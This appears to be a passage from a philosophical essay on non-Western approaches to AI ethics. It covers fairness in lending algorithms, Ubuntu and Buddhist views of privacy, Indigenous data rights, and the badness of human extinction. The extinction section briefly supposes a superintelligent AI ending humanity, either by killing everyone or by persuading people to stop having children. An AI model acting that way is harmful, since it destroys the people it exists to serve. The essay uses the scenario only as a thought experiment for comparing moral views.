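Developers also have to decide what counts as a correct answer. Tiribelli's *Inequalities and artificial intelligence* describes a system that many American hospitals used to choose patients for special care. It treated past medical spending as a sign of need, although less had typically been spent on black patients' care. Even a model that predicted spending equally well for everyone would have ranked black patients too low.

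### Borrowing in circles

Suppose that the second group borrows in circles of five, and that a circle fails if the bank refuses any member. If approvals are independent, a circle's chance of success is 0.45 to the fifth power, or about 1.8%. The group has twenty circles, so usually none of them gets its loan. The model still passes both tests, even though on average only about two people in the second group receive money, compared with 45 in the first.

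The independence assumption is harsh, because people choose partners they trust. If they chose perfectly, ten of the circles would contain only people who would repay. Each of these circles would have about a 33% chance (0.8 to the fifth power) of getting loans, so about 16 people would get them. The gap would be smaller but still large.

This doesn't refute statistical fairness, because the bank could count the people who receive money instead of the people the model approves. The equal approval test would then fail by a wide margin. The original test used the wrong unit, but a developer couldn't learn that from the test itself, and someone who had only the application forms might never learn that the circles exist. The easiest way to find out is to ask the borrowers. Relational thinkers are right to insist on this, although a statistician can agree without taking any view of personhood.

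If the all-or-nothing rule is the bank's own, the bank could then drop it. If the rule is the borrowers' custom, the bank could assess each circle as a whole, since five people who vouch for one another may be a better risk than any of them alone.

When the bank refuses one woman, four others lose their loans because of her. They may then leave her out of the next circle, a harm that is harder to count than the lost loans. A utilitarian would count the resulting unhappiness. On Metz's theory, a lender who knowingly turns friends against each other also fails to respect their capacity for relationship, which is wrong even if they soon get over it.

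### Bias as harm to a community

In *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020), a paper for Harvard's Carr Center for Human Rights Policy, Sabelo Mhlambi argues that the harms of automated decisions matter because they violate personhood as Ubuntu understands it. AI developers have instead inherited a Western view that being rational makes someone a person.

According to Wright (2020), in *Research summary*, Mhlambi takes Ubuntu to rest on social progress, social harmony and human dignity. Software that marginalises a community damages these, and whoever is to blame can lose their personhood and later regain it. Wright adds that a machine might also lose and regain personhood. The idea makes more sense for the people who deploy the machine, since they can apologise and put things right.

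Mhlambi's history of ideas explains less than Mhlambi suggests. The hospital system went wrong because spending is a poor measure of need, and that mistake can be explained without a theory of the person. In an interview quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Can an Ancient African Philosophy Save Us from AI Bias?* (2021), Mhlambi makes the plainer point that AI systems will keep reproducing historic inequalities unless people examine how those inequalities persist. The bank with the ethnic minority applicants is a good example. Ubuntu adds a reason to think that a community can suffer a wrong beyond the sum of the refusals its members receive.

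Harmony is a risky standard, though. In *Relational Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Virginia Dignum, a computer scientist at Umeå University in Sweden, adapts a rule from medical ethics. The rule permits breaching an ethical principle if doing so will probably enhance communal relationships. A bank manager could use it to justify refusing loans to an unpopular minority because lending to them would upset the neighbours. Dignum also writes that nobody's rights are greater than anyone else's, and the rule is safe only if it includes that limit. An error-rate test is useful here because it gives the minority evidence that the neighbours can't easily dismiss.

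### Should the system exist at all?

Abeba Birhane, then a cognitive scientist at University College Dublin, doubts that better measurement is enough. In *Algorithmic injustice* (2021), she asks developers to find out what a tool is for and whom it benefits and harms before trying to make it equally accurate for everyone.

Her argument has four parts. First, people who suffer a harm are usually better at recognising it than the engineers who caused it, so work on fairness should start with their experience. Second, accurate data can still be biased. Data on who repaid their loans may correctly record the effects of discrimination, so cleaning the data would not remove the injustice. Third, developers who find that people in one neighbourhood default more often should try to understand why, rather than just use the pattern to predict the next default. Fourth, sorting people changes their lives.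 For example, someone whom a model labels unemployable loses chances that might have proved the label wrong.

According to *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues, 2021), facial recognition helped police in Delhi arrest more than a thousand protesters in January 2020. An official statement defended the software by saying that it sees only faces, not faith or clothes. Equal accuracy for Hindus and Muslims would not have shown that the police should be identifying protesters. *Not all biases are bad* similarly concludes that a medical AI system can be unjust without any technical bias if its purpose undermines equal respect among patients.

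This is the biggest change that relational critics make to the idea of an unfair system, and no choice of unit would capture it. Yet Birhane still needs the tests. One study she cites compared error rates and found that pedestrian detection systems make more errors with dark-skinned people, who could hardly have noticed the difference themselves. Birhane concedes that some harms are invisible to both designers and communities, and that it is difficult to know how to ask about them.

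She also holds that definitions of fairness should stay partly open, because societies' views of what is fair change. She denies that this is relativism, and it need not be, but she gives no way to tell whether a new definition is better than the one it replaces.

Birhane's argument does not depend on Ubuntu, which she names as one relational view among several. Her main sources are Black feminist thought, especially the work of the American sociologist Patricia Hill Collins, and a branch of cognitive science that treats knowing as something people do together. St. Johns, in *Against Relationality*, replies that critics have complained for over 100 years that the West is becoming mechanical and mathematical. Birhane also draws support from a passage by Alicia Juarrero about Renaissance thinkers like Montaigne, and from the American anthropologist Clifford Geertz. These Western precedents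 weaken her contrast between relational thought and the Western tradition, but not her questions about purpose and power.

A broader danger is that "unfair" comes to mean any fault. *Beyond the Algorithm* describes a hypothetical medical system that correctly identifies a patient's risk and recommends a proven treatment, without considering her family obligations or whether she can keep up the treatment. This is poor care by Ubuntu's standards, and that judgment seems right. But it is unfair only if some patients get such care more often than others, or if the clinic listens to some patients and ignores the rest.

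### When one record is not one person

The borrowing circles are invented, but the mistake they illustrate is common. Sambasivan and colleagues point out that statistical fairness depends on each record in a dataset corresponding to one person, an assumption so familiar that researchers rarely state it.

The Google Research team interviewed 36 researchers, activists and lawyers, each with 10 to 30 years' experience working with marginalised communities or on social justice. Twenty-four of them lived in India. The interviews lasted an hour, and the team sorted the transcripts by theme. It also studied Indian news reports, policies and AI systems, starting in 2009 with Aadhaar, the national biometric identity scheme.

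Respondents described women who borrow phones and men who answer household surveys on women's behalf. Lending apps were using phone data to assess people without a credit history, and popular ones looked for borrowers who called their parents every day and had stored more than 58 contacts. One researcher had found that women overwhelmingly took out loans in the names of male relatives, to avoid what they saw as gender bias in credit scoring, and repaid the loans themselves. The lender's records attribute those repayments to the men, so an auditor who used the records to compare error rates for men and women would make the same mistake. Analysing households instead of individuals might help, but a model can misjudge Indian households too. Members of the Hijra community, a marginalised intersex and transgender group, may share a home, which a system that expects families can mistake for fraud.

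Nearly all the respondents discussed India's reservations, or quotas, as a way to make algorithms fair. The constitution first established these quotas for Dalits, who are at the bottom of the caste order, and for the Indigenous peoples known as Adivasis. Governments later extended them to other groups. This approach still uses statistics and resembles the equal approval test, but its purpose is to repair centuries of subordination. Sambasivan and colleagues trace the popular error-rate tests to American legal thinking. A developer who defined fairness only as equal error rates might report the quotas themselves as a bias.

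The study shows that these problems occur, but not how often. The team interviewed experts about communities, found some of those experts through personal contacts, and held all the interviews in English. A stronger test would compare lenders' records with what household members say, when interviewed separately, about who spent and repaid each loan.

The study is also weak evidence for any traditional Indian ethic, because it draws partly on B. R. Ambedkar, the Dalit leader who fought the caste system. Caste is itself an inherited order of relationships, so the study's case for local standards of fairness is partly a case against a local tradition.

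### Equal offers and unequal power

Even if the women in the study had received loan offers as often as men, Mhlambi and Tiribelli (2023) would still want to know how much control the women had over the money. In *Decolonizing AI Ethics*, they argue that AI ethicists understand autonomy too narrowly, as the ability to reason and choose for oneself, and so overlook harms that go back to colonial rule. They want a relational account of autonomy that draws on Ubuntu and existing work in moral philosophy.

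Simona Tiribelli, a philosopher at the University of Macerata, applies this idea to inequality. She argues that the usual principle of fairness treats people mainly as recipients, and that people given an equal share of opportunities may lack the power to use them. In the invented bank, the model approves 45 people in the second group, but hardly any of them can use the approval. She also notes that oppression can shape the options people choose from. A woman who borrows in her brother's name may be choosing sensibly, but only because lenders have left her with poor options.

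This is a gap in the usual tests, but it's hard to fill without paternalism. If outsiders can declare a woman's choice a product of oppression, they can also overrule it. Ikuenobe describes relational autonomy as the community helping or guiding a person to choose freely, and a brother who takes over his sister's loan might say he was doing that.

### People who never reach the test

A fairness test covers only the people in the data. Suppose that in another community of 100 adults, only 40 have the phone and the language they need to apply. If the bank approves 45% of those 40, it passes the equal approval test but makes only 18 loans. It would have made 45 if all 100 adults had applied and been approved at the same rate.

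Gwagwa, Kazim and Hilliard (2022), in *The role of the African value of Ubuntu in global AI inclusion*, treat this kind of exclusion as a central ethical problem for sub-Saharan Africa. They describe three excluded groups: the uncounted, who are in no database; the unaccounted, whom databases cover only partly; and the discounted, who are in databases but have too little money to interest the governments or companies that might serve them. Better data could help the first two groups, but companies already have data on the discounted and ignore it.

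Being included in the data can also harm people. In the Indian cities of Panchkula and Nagpur, employers gave Dalit sanitation workers trackers with cameras and microphones, and some women avoided using the toilet for fear of the camera. Whether people should be able to refuse such collection is a question of privacy and consent, but also of fairness, because the workers who had to wear the devices were poor and low-caste.

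Language excludes people as well. Sambasivan and colleagues wrote in 2021 that many AI systems in India worked in English, which only about 10% of Indians understood. Thirty Indian languages have more than a million speakers each. The people who define fairness are also a narrow group. The team found that only one of 138 papers at the field's leading conference in 2019 and 2020 engaged substantially with a non-Western setting.

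Gwagwa and colleagues want Africans to help frame the principles of AI ethics and to say on what terms they wish to take part. They present Ubuntu as a way to put shared principles such as justice and solidarity into practice, not as a replacement for them. This modest claim is probably right. Almost any theory of justice gives people grounds to object to the exclusion of half a continent, and the paper describes no case in which Ubuntu and an ordinary principle of justice would lead to opposite conclusions.

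### What developers should do

These authors would give the bank's developers rather different instructions. Mhlambi would tell them to slow down. In an interview that the Berkman Klein Center (2020) published in part, he says that a process which seeks fairness and consensus will always be slow, and that this is fine. But the delay would hurt applicants whom the old system is still refusing, so the bank would need to treat them better in the meantime.

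Birhane would want the developers to talk to those applicants first and to be willing to abandon the model. She deliberately offers no toolkit. Tiribelli rejects what she calls parity models, which even out a system's results but leave the underlying inequality in place. She would have the developers use AI to find the causes of that inequality. This calls for caution because, as Birhane points out, machine learning finds correlations but does not explain them. A model might show that one district has worse credit histories, but someone would still have to find out whether lenders had avoided it for decades.

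Gwagwa and colleagues would add written guidance on how to include historically marginalised people. Dignum recommends impact assessments and teams that include social scientists and philosophers, and thinks regulators should judge a system by its results, whether or not it counts as AI.

Sambasivan and colleagues have the most practical list. They want developers to build ties with the community workers who collect the data, check for bias by caste and religion as well as gender, and design for people who can't read or have no reliable connection. They also want users to have a meaningful way to complain. One respondent described a blind passenger who wanted to pay electronically, as the app allowed. The driver insisted on cash and drove off, and the passenger had no way to report it. The company could not have counted that refusal in any fairness test because it had no record of it.

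## Does privacy matter less, or differently?

Fuller records could have helped the ride company serve its blind passenger better, but they would also have given it more power over everyone who used the app. Goodman (2022), in *Privacy without persons*, finds a similar tension in European law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need for a task. But an auditor checking a system for bias has to know who belongs to which group, and the law often discourages companies from collecting that data. How much weight privacy should get depends on why it matters and whose privacy it is.

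### Control and consent

In the standard model, privacy is an individual's control over information about themselves. The American legal scholar Alan Westin set out this model, and Bengio and colleagues' glossary follows it. The GDPR covers any information that relates to an identifiable person, with stricter rules for categories such as health and genetic data, and European regulators justify this protection on the grounds of human dignity. Olinger, Britz and Olivier, in *Western privacy and/or Ubuntu*, describe governments around the world drafting laws to give citizens this kind of control. People usually exercise it by giving or refusing consent once an organisation has told them what it plans to do with their information.

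Consent works badly when nobody knows what researchers will do with the data. A biobank, which stores samples and health records for use in many studies, asks donors to agree to research that no one has designed yet. Goodman cites a report that confusion over the GDPR has stalled at least 40 studies of cancer risks.

Consent also covers only the person who gives it. The legal scholar Salome Viljoen, whom Goodman discusses, points out that companies collect data about some people to draw conclusions about others. If a lender learns from people who agreed to share their data that residents of one district often default, it can refuse a loan to a resident who never agreed to share anything.

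People also often have no real choice about sharing their data. *Understanding the Theory of Collective Rights* (2020), a concept note from Cape Town, uses state identity projects in South Africa to question the "privacy paradox," the puzzle that people say they value privacy but give their data away. Someone who needs identity papers to collect a pension will hand over her data however much she values privacy.

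A defender of the standard model could accept all of this and ask for better consent, but relational critics want to change the model itself. Some writers on Ubuntu think that members of a group should be open with one another, while some Buddhists deny that there is a permanent self for privacy to protect. Indigenous data movements claim control of data for whole peoples.

### Openness within the family

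Van Norren (2020) writes in *The ethics of artificial intelligence through the lens of Ubuntu* that Ubuntu favours transparency to group members over individual privacy, including in medicine. The clearest example would be a disease that people want to hide.

Ndebele, Mfutso-Bengo and Masiye (2008), in *HIV/AIDS reduces the relevance of the principle of individual medical confidentiality*, argue that doctors in southern Africa should involve a patient's relatives. They write that among Bantu-speaking peoples the extended family chooses the treatment, helps pay for it and nurses the patient at home, and that traditional healers see patients with relatives present. Relatives who don't know the diagnosis can't remind the patient to take the drugs, and they may catch the virus themselves. Secrecy also distances the patient from the people most likely to help. Gandiya (1995) had already defended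 a similar principle for African medicine in *Family Confidentiality*, a name that fits because the family can still keep the diagnosis from everyone else.

The argument for telling relatives about a patient's HIV is weaker than it looks. Ndebele and colleagues report that patients used to be happy for doctors to inform their relatives, except about sexually transmitted infections. In southern Africa people mostly catch HIV through sex, so the custom seems to support keeping an HIV diagnosis confidential. They answer that HIV is a family affair, since a patient's spouse or children may also have it. That is a good reason to tell the spouse, but not an uncle. They also claim that it is easy to tell from someone's appearance whether they have HIV, which is false because people can carry the virus for years without symptoms. Their argument from the cost of treatment is also weaker now that many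 public clinics in the region provide the drugs free.

African scholars disagree about whether privacy is foreign to the continent. Mujib Jimoh describes a dispute between two legal scholars, Yilma and Makulilo. Yilma accuses Makulilo of treating privacy as a Western import on the basis of Ubuntu, which Yilma considers a mostly southern African idea. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Looking Back to Forge Ahead* argues that scholars found little need for privacy in Africa because they were looking for the European or American kind. *The Muddle that is Africa and Privacy*, from CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, likewise attributes the mistake to a narrow understanding of communal life. These critics are probably right. A custom of telling relatives about an illness is evidence of whom people trust, and someone who follows it may still be horrified if an employer finds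 out.

### An Ubuntu framework for health research

Odero, Nderitu and Samuel (2024), in *The Ubuntu Way*, propose a framework for health research that uses AI. One of their worries is "ethics dumping," in which researchers from richer countries train algorithms on African health data in ways that the rules at home would not allow. They keep the usual standards of research ethics and add four principles:

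- **Communalism and openness.** Researchers should consider what a system does to a whole community, work with its members and make the system's decisions understandable to them.
- **Harmony and support.** Systems should help community health services and leave nobody out, and the community should be able to hold developers to account, including for misuse of data.
- **Research prioritisation and community empowerment.** Research should go ahead only if there is infrastructure to share the resulting technology fairly, with the most vulnerable people in mind.
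- **Community-oriented decision-making.** Consent often needs communal approval and the support of local gatekeepers as well as the individual's agreement.

Odero and colleagues list privacy among the concerns that any research must address, but they don't discuss how openness fits with medical confidentiality. Everything they say about openness is about what researchers owe the community, and on this reading the two don't conflict. A hospital that trains a model to find tuberculosis on chest X-rays can disclose who paid for the model, how it works and how often it is wrong without disclosing whose X-rays it used. A conflict arises only if openness also means that patients owe their neighbours an account of their health, as van Norren's remark about medicine suggests.

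Metz's theory fits the first reading better. In a chapter of Soniewicka's *The Ethics of Reproductive Genetics* (2018), Metz argues that people identify with each other partly by being transparent about the terms of their interaction and letting each other choose voluntarily. He therefore bases informed consent on cooperation, whereas most Western bioethicists base it on autonomy. A researcher who tricks someone into giving blood has manipulated her instead of cooperating with her, even if no harm follows. By the same reasoning, a doctor who secretly informs a patient's family has also manipulated her, and would do better to persuade her to tell them herself.

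The framework would make confidentiality less secure where Odero and colleagues link communalism with seeking the greatest good for the greatest number. If that were the test, a clinic could publish one patient's diagnosis whenever enough neighbours stood to benefit. This is utilitarianism, which Metz's version of Ubuntu rules out.

### Privacy without a self

The Buddhist challenge is more basic, because it concerns the person whose privacy is at stake. Goodman's argument against the usual defence of privacy has two premises:

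1. The usual defence holds that people have a right to control certain information because it belongs to a self that has dignity and remains the same over time.
2. No such self exists.
3. So the usual defence fails.

The second premise is the doctrine that Śāntideva relied on. Goodman supports it with an ancient dialogue in which King Milinda denies that his chariot is its wheels, its axle, all of its parts together or something beyond them. The monk Nāgasena concludes that "chariot" and "Nāgasena" are only convenient names. The king concedes too easily, since many people would reply that a chariot is its parts when they are properly assembled.

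A defender of privacy could also reject the first premise as too demanding. A woman has an interest in what happens to her medical records as long as she will remember today and suffer tomorrow if they leak, and even a Buddhist can accept this.

The conclusion also doesn't establish that privacy is unimportant, which would require the further premise that nothing else could justify it. In *Stimuli from selected non-Western approaches to AI ethics*, Ziesche (2023) attributes this stronger view to Goodman and writes that without personal identity, privacy concerns are "unfounded," but Goodman doesn't say this. He accepts that persons exist by convention, much as we can talk about what China wants without believing that a country has a mind, and he thinks conventions can deserve to be taken seriously.

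Soraj Hongladarom, a philosopher at Chulalongkorn University in Bangkok, builds a defence of privacy on the same convention. Hongladarom (2016), in *A Buddhist Theory of Privacy*, argues that the grounds for privacy should be pragmatic, not metaphysical. Put together with his other writings, the argument runs as follows:

1. Persons exist by convention, though no permanent self lies beneath them.
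2. People value a society that respects its members and denies the authorities absolute power.
3. Such a society needs privacy.
4. So its members should have privacy rights.

In an interview with the Buddhist magazine Tricycle (2021), Soraj Hongladarom calls privacy a "skillful means," a Buddhist term for teaching that suits the pupil. He says that Thai people find it foreign to hear that they must respect privacy for the sake of autonomy, and that people will not adopt a practice if the beliefs behind it stay foreign to them. But in The Good Robot podcast episode *Soraj Hongladarom on Machine Enlightenment* (2022), he says that a Buddhist code for AI would look much like a European one, privacy rights included.

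The weak point is the second premise. If most people in a country come to value order more than limits on the state, the argument gives them no reason to keep privacy, and a government could use the argument to excuse surveillance. Hongladarom also holds that anyone who collects data must do so compassionately and for the benefit of the people concerned, but this is only a partial answer, because rulers tend to think they already do.

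In an earlier paper, *Privacy, the Individual and Bioinformatics* (2008), Hongladarom argues instead that a person's data are part of what makes up the conventional self, so respect for the person requires respect for the data. He defines someone's "core" information as any set that uniquely identifies them, and defines a group's core information in the same way. This is a poor guide to what is sensitive, because it includes a passport number, which reveals almost nothing, but excludes an HIV diagnosis on its own, which can ruin a life. He does better when he says that the line between core and other information is a practical one, and that the people concerned should mostly draw it themselves.

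Hongladarom and Goodman thus agree about the self but disagree about the right to privacy. Hongladarom keeps the right and gives it a new foundation, while Goodman says he isn't interested in justifying it. He prefers the American philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which defines privacy as information flowing in ways that suit the setting. For example, a doctor may pass a test result to a colleague but not to a newspaper. Under this theory, consent is not always necessary or always sufficient.

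Goodman also ranks privacy below the concern that online advertisers make money by stirring up craving. Buddhists trace suffering to craving, ignorance and aversion. Goodman would object just as strongly if advertisers learned to stir up craving with synthetic data or other methods that reveal nothing about any individual, and to that extent he calls privacy a "red herring."

He raises a good objection to his own view. If privacy can survive as a useful convention, why can't dignity and the autonomous self? He replies that conventions that strengthen our sense of self may cause more suffering, but he offers no evidence that European privacy law has made anyone suffer in this way. He also ends up saying that advertisers who treat people as mere consumers affront their dignity, which suggests that the convention of dignity is hard to do without.

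### When a people claims its data

If a person is a conventional unit, a community may be one too, and Hongladarom thinks his approach explains group privacy better than the standard model does. His example is a Thai project, begun in 2003, to map common genetic variations. The researchers chose 32 healthy people from about 6,000 volunteers and hoped to learn about both disease and "who the Thais really were." All 32 signed consent forms, but they couldn't consent on behalf of a nation. A genetic profile of an ethnic group could help someone discriminate against members who never took part.

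Indigenous peoples have made the most developed claims of this kind. They assert group rights, which a people holds as a whole and which do not reduce to the rights of its members. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles: collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. These complement the earlier FAIR principles, under which scientists should make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A dataset about a tribe could meet every FAIR standard even if the tribe had no say in its use.

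In New Zealand, the Māori data sovereignty network Te Mana Raraunga defines Māori data as digital information about or from Māori people, their language, culture, resources or environments. Measurements of a river can therefore be Māori data, although the GDPR would not protect them because they describe no identifiable person. Under the network's 2018 principles, individual rights, including privacy, must be balanced against the rights of the group, which will prevail in some contexts.

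A dispute in Arizona shows why a people might want such rights. In the early 1990s, researchers at Arizona State University took blood from members of the Havasupai tribe, who understood it was for diabetes research. Scientists later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration, and the migration research contradicted the tribe's account of its origins. The geneticist who led the project maintained that the donors had given broad consent. In 2010 the university agreed to return the samples and pay $700,000. Even perfect consent forms would have left a problem, because the findings concerned the whole tribe and each donor could consent only for herself.

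The Havasupai wanted protection from outsiders, which is different from openness among relatives. Afrika Techno Policy's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) conflates the two when it describes a shift from individual control to collective ownership and renames privacy "relational integrity." The essay gives no procedure for cases where a community's members disagree.

### One sample, many relatives

Suppose a woman gives a saliva sample to a research database that scientists will use to train disease-prediction models. She carries a rare variant that greatly raises the risk of cancer. Only one person in a thousand has it, so before she gave the sample, the best estimate of her brother's chance of carrying it was 0.1%. It is now about 50%, because she almost certainly inherited the variant from one of their parents, who had a 50% chance of passing it to him too. For a first cousin the figure is about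 12.5%, though neither relative has given the database anything.

Removing her name gives her only limited protection because, as Hongladarom notes, her DNA still identifies her. It can also help identify her relatives. In 2018 Californian police found a serial killer by matching DNA from crime scenes to distant relatives on a genealogy website. A sample may expose family secrets too. *Information management in physician-patient interactions* discusses doctors who test for organ compatibility and accidentally discover that a man is not a child's biological father. If they keep quiet, the patient may feel they have violated his right to know.

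Under individual consent, the woman alone decides whether to give her sample, and her brother has no say. The law can partly fix this without creating a group right. In 2003 Iceland's Supreme Court allowed a young woman to object to the transfer of her dead father's medical records to a national database, because others could infer facts about her own heredity from them.

Family consent would give the brother a vote, but requiring it to be unanimous would stop most research. If twelve close relatives each have an independent 90% chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them agree is only 28%. The woman would also have to tell an estranged brother about her plans in order to ask for his consent. In practice, one senior relative might answer for everybody, since Ndebele and colleagues themselves describe family decisions as hierarchical.

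Their case for openness is much stronger here than it was for HIV. The brother could get screened, and early treatment might save his life. Most people would think his sister ought to tell him, even if she has a right to keep silent. But he might prefer not to know, so she should first ask whether he wants to hear it.

Under community governance, an elected council would approve each project and forbid certain uses, such as selling predictions to insurers. These rules would protect the brother better than any consent form could, because they apply to what people do with the data, no matter who supplied the sample. Such a council would also have given the Havasupai a way to refuse the migration study.

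The council could still wrong the people it represents. Odero and colleagues also require individual consent, so a woman may withhold her sample from a project the council has approved. But refusing is hard for someone who depends on her neighbours, and her relatives' samples will reveal information about her anyway. Another woman may badly want scientists to study her rare illness, but the council could refuse. Odero and colleagues admit that appeals to Ubuntu can silence people in patriarchal communities and that "the community" might be local, national or international. If the second woman lives in Johannesburg and her parents live in a village, it isn't clear which council she answers to.

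Whether she may overrule the council depends on which version of Ubuntu one accepts. Oyowe (2013) notes that some versions put duties to the collective before individual rights, and asks whether Metz's version can support individual freedom. It probably can in the case of her sample, because Metz's idea of cooperation leaves the choice to her. A council has good reason to veto research into the community's origins or supposed weaknesses, but much less reason to veto a study of one woman's illness, provided the researchers don't publish anything that singles out her relatives or her people.

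Under the most defensible arrangement, therefore, nobody would give a sample without agreeing to it, an elected body would limit what researchers may do with the samples, and a member who disagreed could appeal to someone outside the community.

### Does privacy fall or rise?

Privacy matters both less and differently, depending on who is asking for the information. Ndebele and colleagues give less weight to a patient's privacy when her family is asking. The Indigenous data movements strengthen privacy against universities and companies, because a people can now object where only individuals could before. Goodman is the only writer here who clearly makes privacy a lower priority, ranking it below the manipulation of desire, which most privacy laws barely address.

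The larger change is that communities gain a share of the right to privacy, though individuals should keep enough of it to refuse. This would affect how a government spends its money, because clearer consent forms do nothing for the brother, but a council with lawyers and statisticians might help him. It could also help the auditor who needs to know people's ethnicity or caste to check a system for bias. If the auditor had to ask people one by one, those with most to fear might refuse and drop out of the results. A council they trusted could let the auditor examine the data under its supervision and stop the company from keeping a copy.

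## How bad would human extinction be on these views?

Human extinction would affect people alive today and also prevent future people from ever existing. Those future people could never object, whereas a living man can object to how scientists use his sister's saliva sample, even if he never gave one himself. The case for putting extinction first depends largely on whether the absence of future people would be a loss.

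### The longtermist argument

Longtermists believe it doesn't matter morally when a person lives. A child who falls ill in 500 years will suffer as much as one who falls ill today. They also believe future people could vastly outnumber the living. The Blog of the APA's *Longtermism and Its Limits* (2025) describes "strong longtermism" as the view that the interests of future people therefore always trump those of the living. "Always" is too strong, since a longtermist who counts everyone equally would still help the living whenever that did more good overall. But longtermists do have reason to spend much more on preventing extinction.

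Extinction gets special treatment because it is permanent, while most of what people do now has effects that fade or that later generations can undo. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calculates that if a billion people can live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, and each lives for a century, there will be 10 quadrillion future lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or one in 100 million, would save 100 million of those lives on average. UMBAU's *Philosophy Against the Present*, a critique of longtermism, quotes Bostrom's conclusion that such a cut is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives.

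An op-ed in the South African newspaper Daily Maverick quotes a far larger figure from Bostrom, which also counts people who might exist as computer simulations. It also quotes Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, two leading longtermists, who once wrote that one can often begin by ignoring an act's effects over the first 100 or even 1,000 years, a sentence they later deleted. The op-ed objects that such priorities may have nothing to do with the poverty and conflict that Africans face now, but this objection is about which problems deserve attention rather than how bad extinction would be.

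Bostrom's conclusion follows only if it is bad that possible people never get to exist. Someone can care about future people without accepting this. They can believe that we must leave clean water for whoever lives in 2200 and still deny that we must make sure anyone lives then.

### Dying out and being gone

The philosopher Émile P. Torres separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths that going extinct involves. On further-loss views, the absence of humanity is also bad.

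Torres imagines two ways a superintelligent AI system might end humanity. It might kill everyone with drones or engineered diseases, or it might convince everyone, by honest argument, to stop having children, so that the last people die of old age about 120 years later. Nearly everyone would condemn the killing. Equivalence theorists do not object to the second scenario, because nobody is forced or hurt, but further-loss theorists think it would also be a disaster. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes."

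Further-loss theorists disagree about what would be lost. Some utilitarians say it is all the happiness that future people would have had. Other theorists mention unfinished projects such as science, or things people value and want to last, like music and friendship.

Derek Parfit, an English philosopher, asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. With 8 billion people alive, the first war would kill 7.92 billion and the second would kill 80 million more. If only the deaths matter, the step from peace to the first war is 99 times as bad as the step from the first war to the second. Parfit thought the second step was much worse, because it would also end all the history that might have followed.

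Equivalence theorists can still take extinction seriously. Torres mostly accepts their view but thinks people have very strong reasons to prevent extinction, because killing everybody would be the worst possible catastrophe. The victims might also suffer in a way that victims of other disasters do not, since they couldn't console themselves that others would carry on.

Torres also describes a third position, pro-extinctionism, the view that it would be better if there were no human beings. Almost all its supporters oppose killing anyone to bring this about.

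All of these traditions condemn the massacre, so the childless ending is more useful for comparing them. Few of their thinkers discuss human extinction, so most of what follows about the childless ending is inferred from what they wrote about descendants, death or the end of the world.

### Ancestors and the unborn

In the community Ramose describes, the living have duties to both their ancestors and the unborn. According to *Intergenerational Justice and the Environment in Africa* (2024), they owe their ancestors gratitude for a usable environment, and they owe their descendants a usable environment too. Some peoples, including the Oromo of Ethiopia, extend justice and respect to other species and to the earth.

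The philosopher Kevin Behrens turned this belief into an argument in 2012. Western philosophers have long struggled to say whom we wrong if we ruin the land, because our choices affect who is born, and the people who inherit it might never have existed had we acted otherwise. Behrens held that the land belongs to all generations and that people thank their ancestors by passing it on in good condition. A duty of gratitude to ancestors is easier to explain because they actually lived. Kwasi Wiredu went further and wrote that the Western debate about whether the unborn have rights would leave any traditional African "nonplussed."

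Rudolph Nyamudo, a philosopher at the University of South Africa, argues in *Moral Duties Towards Future Generations* (2026) that the unborn have dignity too, for two reasons. First, the unborn belong to the community because lasting relationships produce new people, a link that a non-religious reader can accept. Second, they already influence what the living do, as when expectant parents choose a name and set aside clothes. One objection is that personhood has to be earned through conduct, and the unborn can't yet do anything for anyone. Nyamudo replies that potential relationships count as well.

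Both reasons work best for people who will in fact be born. A couple who prepare for a baby and then decide not to have one have not insulted the baby's dignity. Behrens's argument from gratitude might also give us a reason to avoid extinction itself. If people can repay their ancestors only by being good to their descendants, then a generation that let humanity end would leave the debt unpaid, which would be a further loss even if it hurt nobody. But one could also read the duty as binding only those who have successors.

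Older beliefs give a clearer answer. Mbiti, the theologian whom Menkiti quoted, wrote that the dead remain among the "living-dead" for as long as someone remembers them by name, and that to die without children is to be cut off from human society. If this is true, even a painless extinction would harm all the dead the last generation still remembered. Metz's theory leaves out ancestors, so it gives no such reason to think extinction is bad. Couples who freely choose to have no children still respect people's capacity for relationship, so his theory is probably closer to an equivalence view.

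Mbiti also claimed that traditional Africans had almost no idea of a distant future, a claim that Gyekye and others reject. Even if Mbiti was wrong, the duties these writers describe are modest compared with Bostrom's. Behrens thought that a generation could ask its predecessors only to anticipate its basic needs and try to make sure it can meet them. This duty to leave enough for whoever comes doesn't require filling the galaxy with people.

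Nyamudo comes closest to setting a priority. In Nyamudo's example, a state has saved gold for future generations when a storm destroys many houses. Nyamudo argues that the state should spend the gold on the people stranded by the storm, because they are in danger now, whereas the threat to future people is "merely probable." The state can also save more gold later, and it is the living who will save it. Future people also depend on the living to be born.

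Nyamudo's case does not show that preventing extinction should come second. It is good evidence about savings but weak evidence about extinction, because a state can replace gold, while no one could replace humanity. And if future people depend on the living, whatever threatens all the living also threatens them.

### The family line

Mencius gave Confucians their best-known reason to have children when he said that, of the three ways to be a bad son, the worst is to leave no descendants. He was explaining why the sage-king Shun had married without telling his parents, who would have forbidden it.

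*What Is the Meaning of Reproduction for Individuals* (2025), a Confucian essay on the worldwide fall in birth rates, adds a reason that does not depend on obeying one's parents. According to the *Book of Changes*, the great virtue of Heaven and Earth is to give life. The seventh-century scholar Kong Yingda explained that this virtue is great because Heaven and Earth give life constantly, and would not be great if they ever stopped. Confucian rites for the dead also present each life as connected to those before and after it. The essay compares a life to a light that was lit by earlier ones and will light the next.

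Together, these ideas make Confucianism the tradition that most clearly implies a further loss. If everyone stopped having children, every family line would end and nobody would be left to perform the rites. The essay doesn't discuss extinction, and it treats having a child as a choice that modern people may decline. But it can be acceptable for one person to decline even if it would be a loss for everyone to do so. Sidgwick similarly saw nothing obviously wrong with one person's celibacy, and called it a crime only if everyone adopted it.

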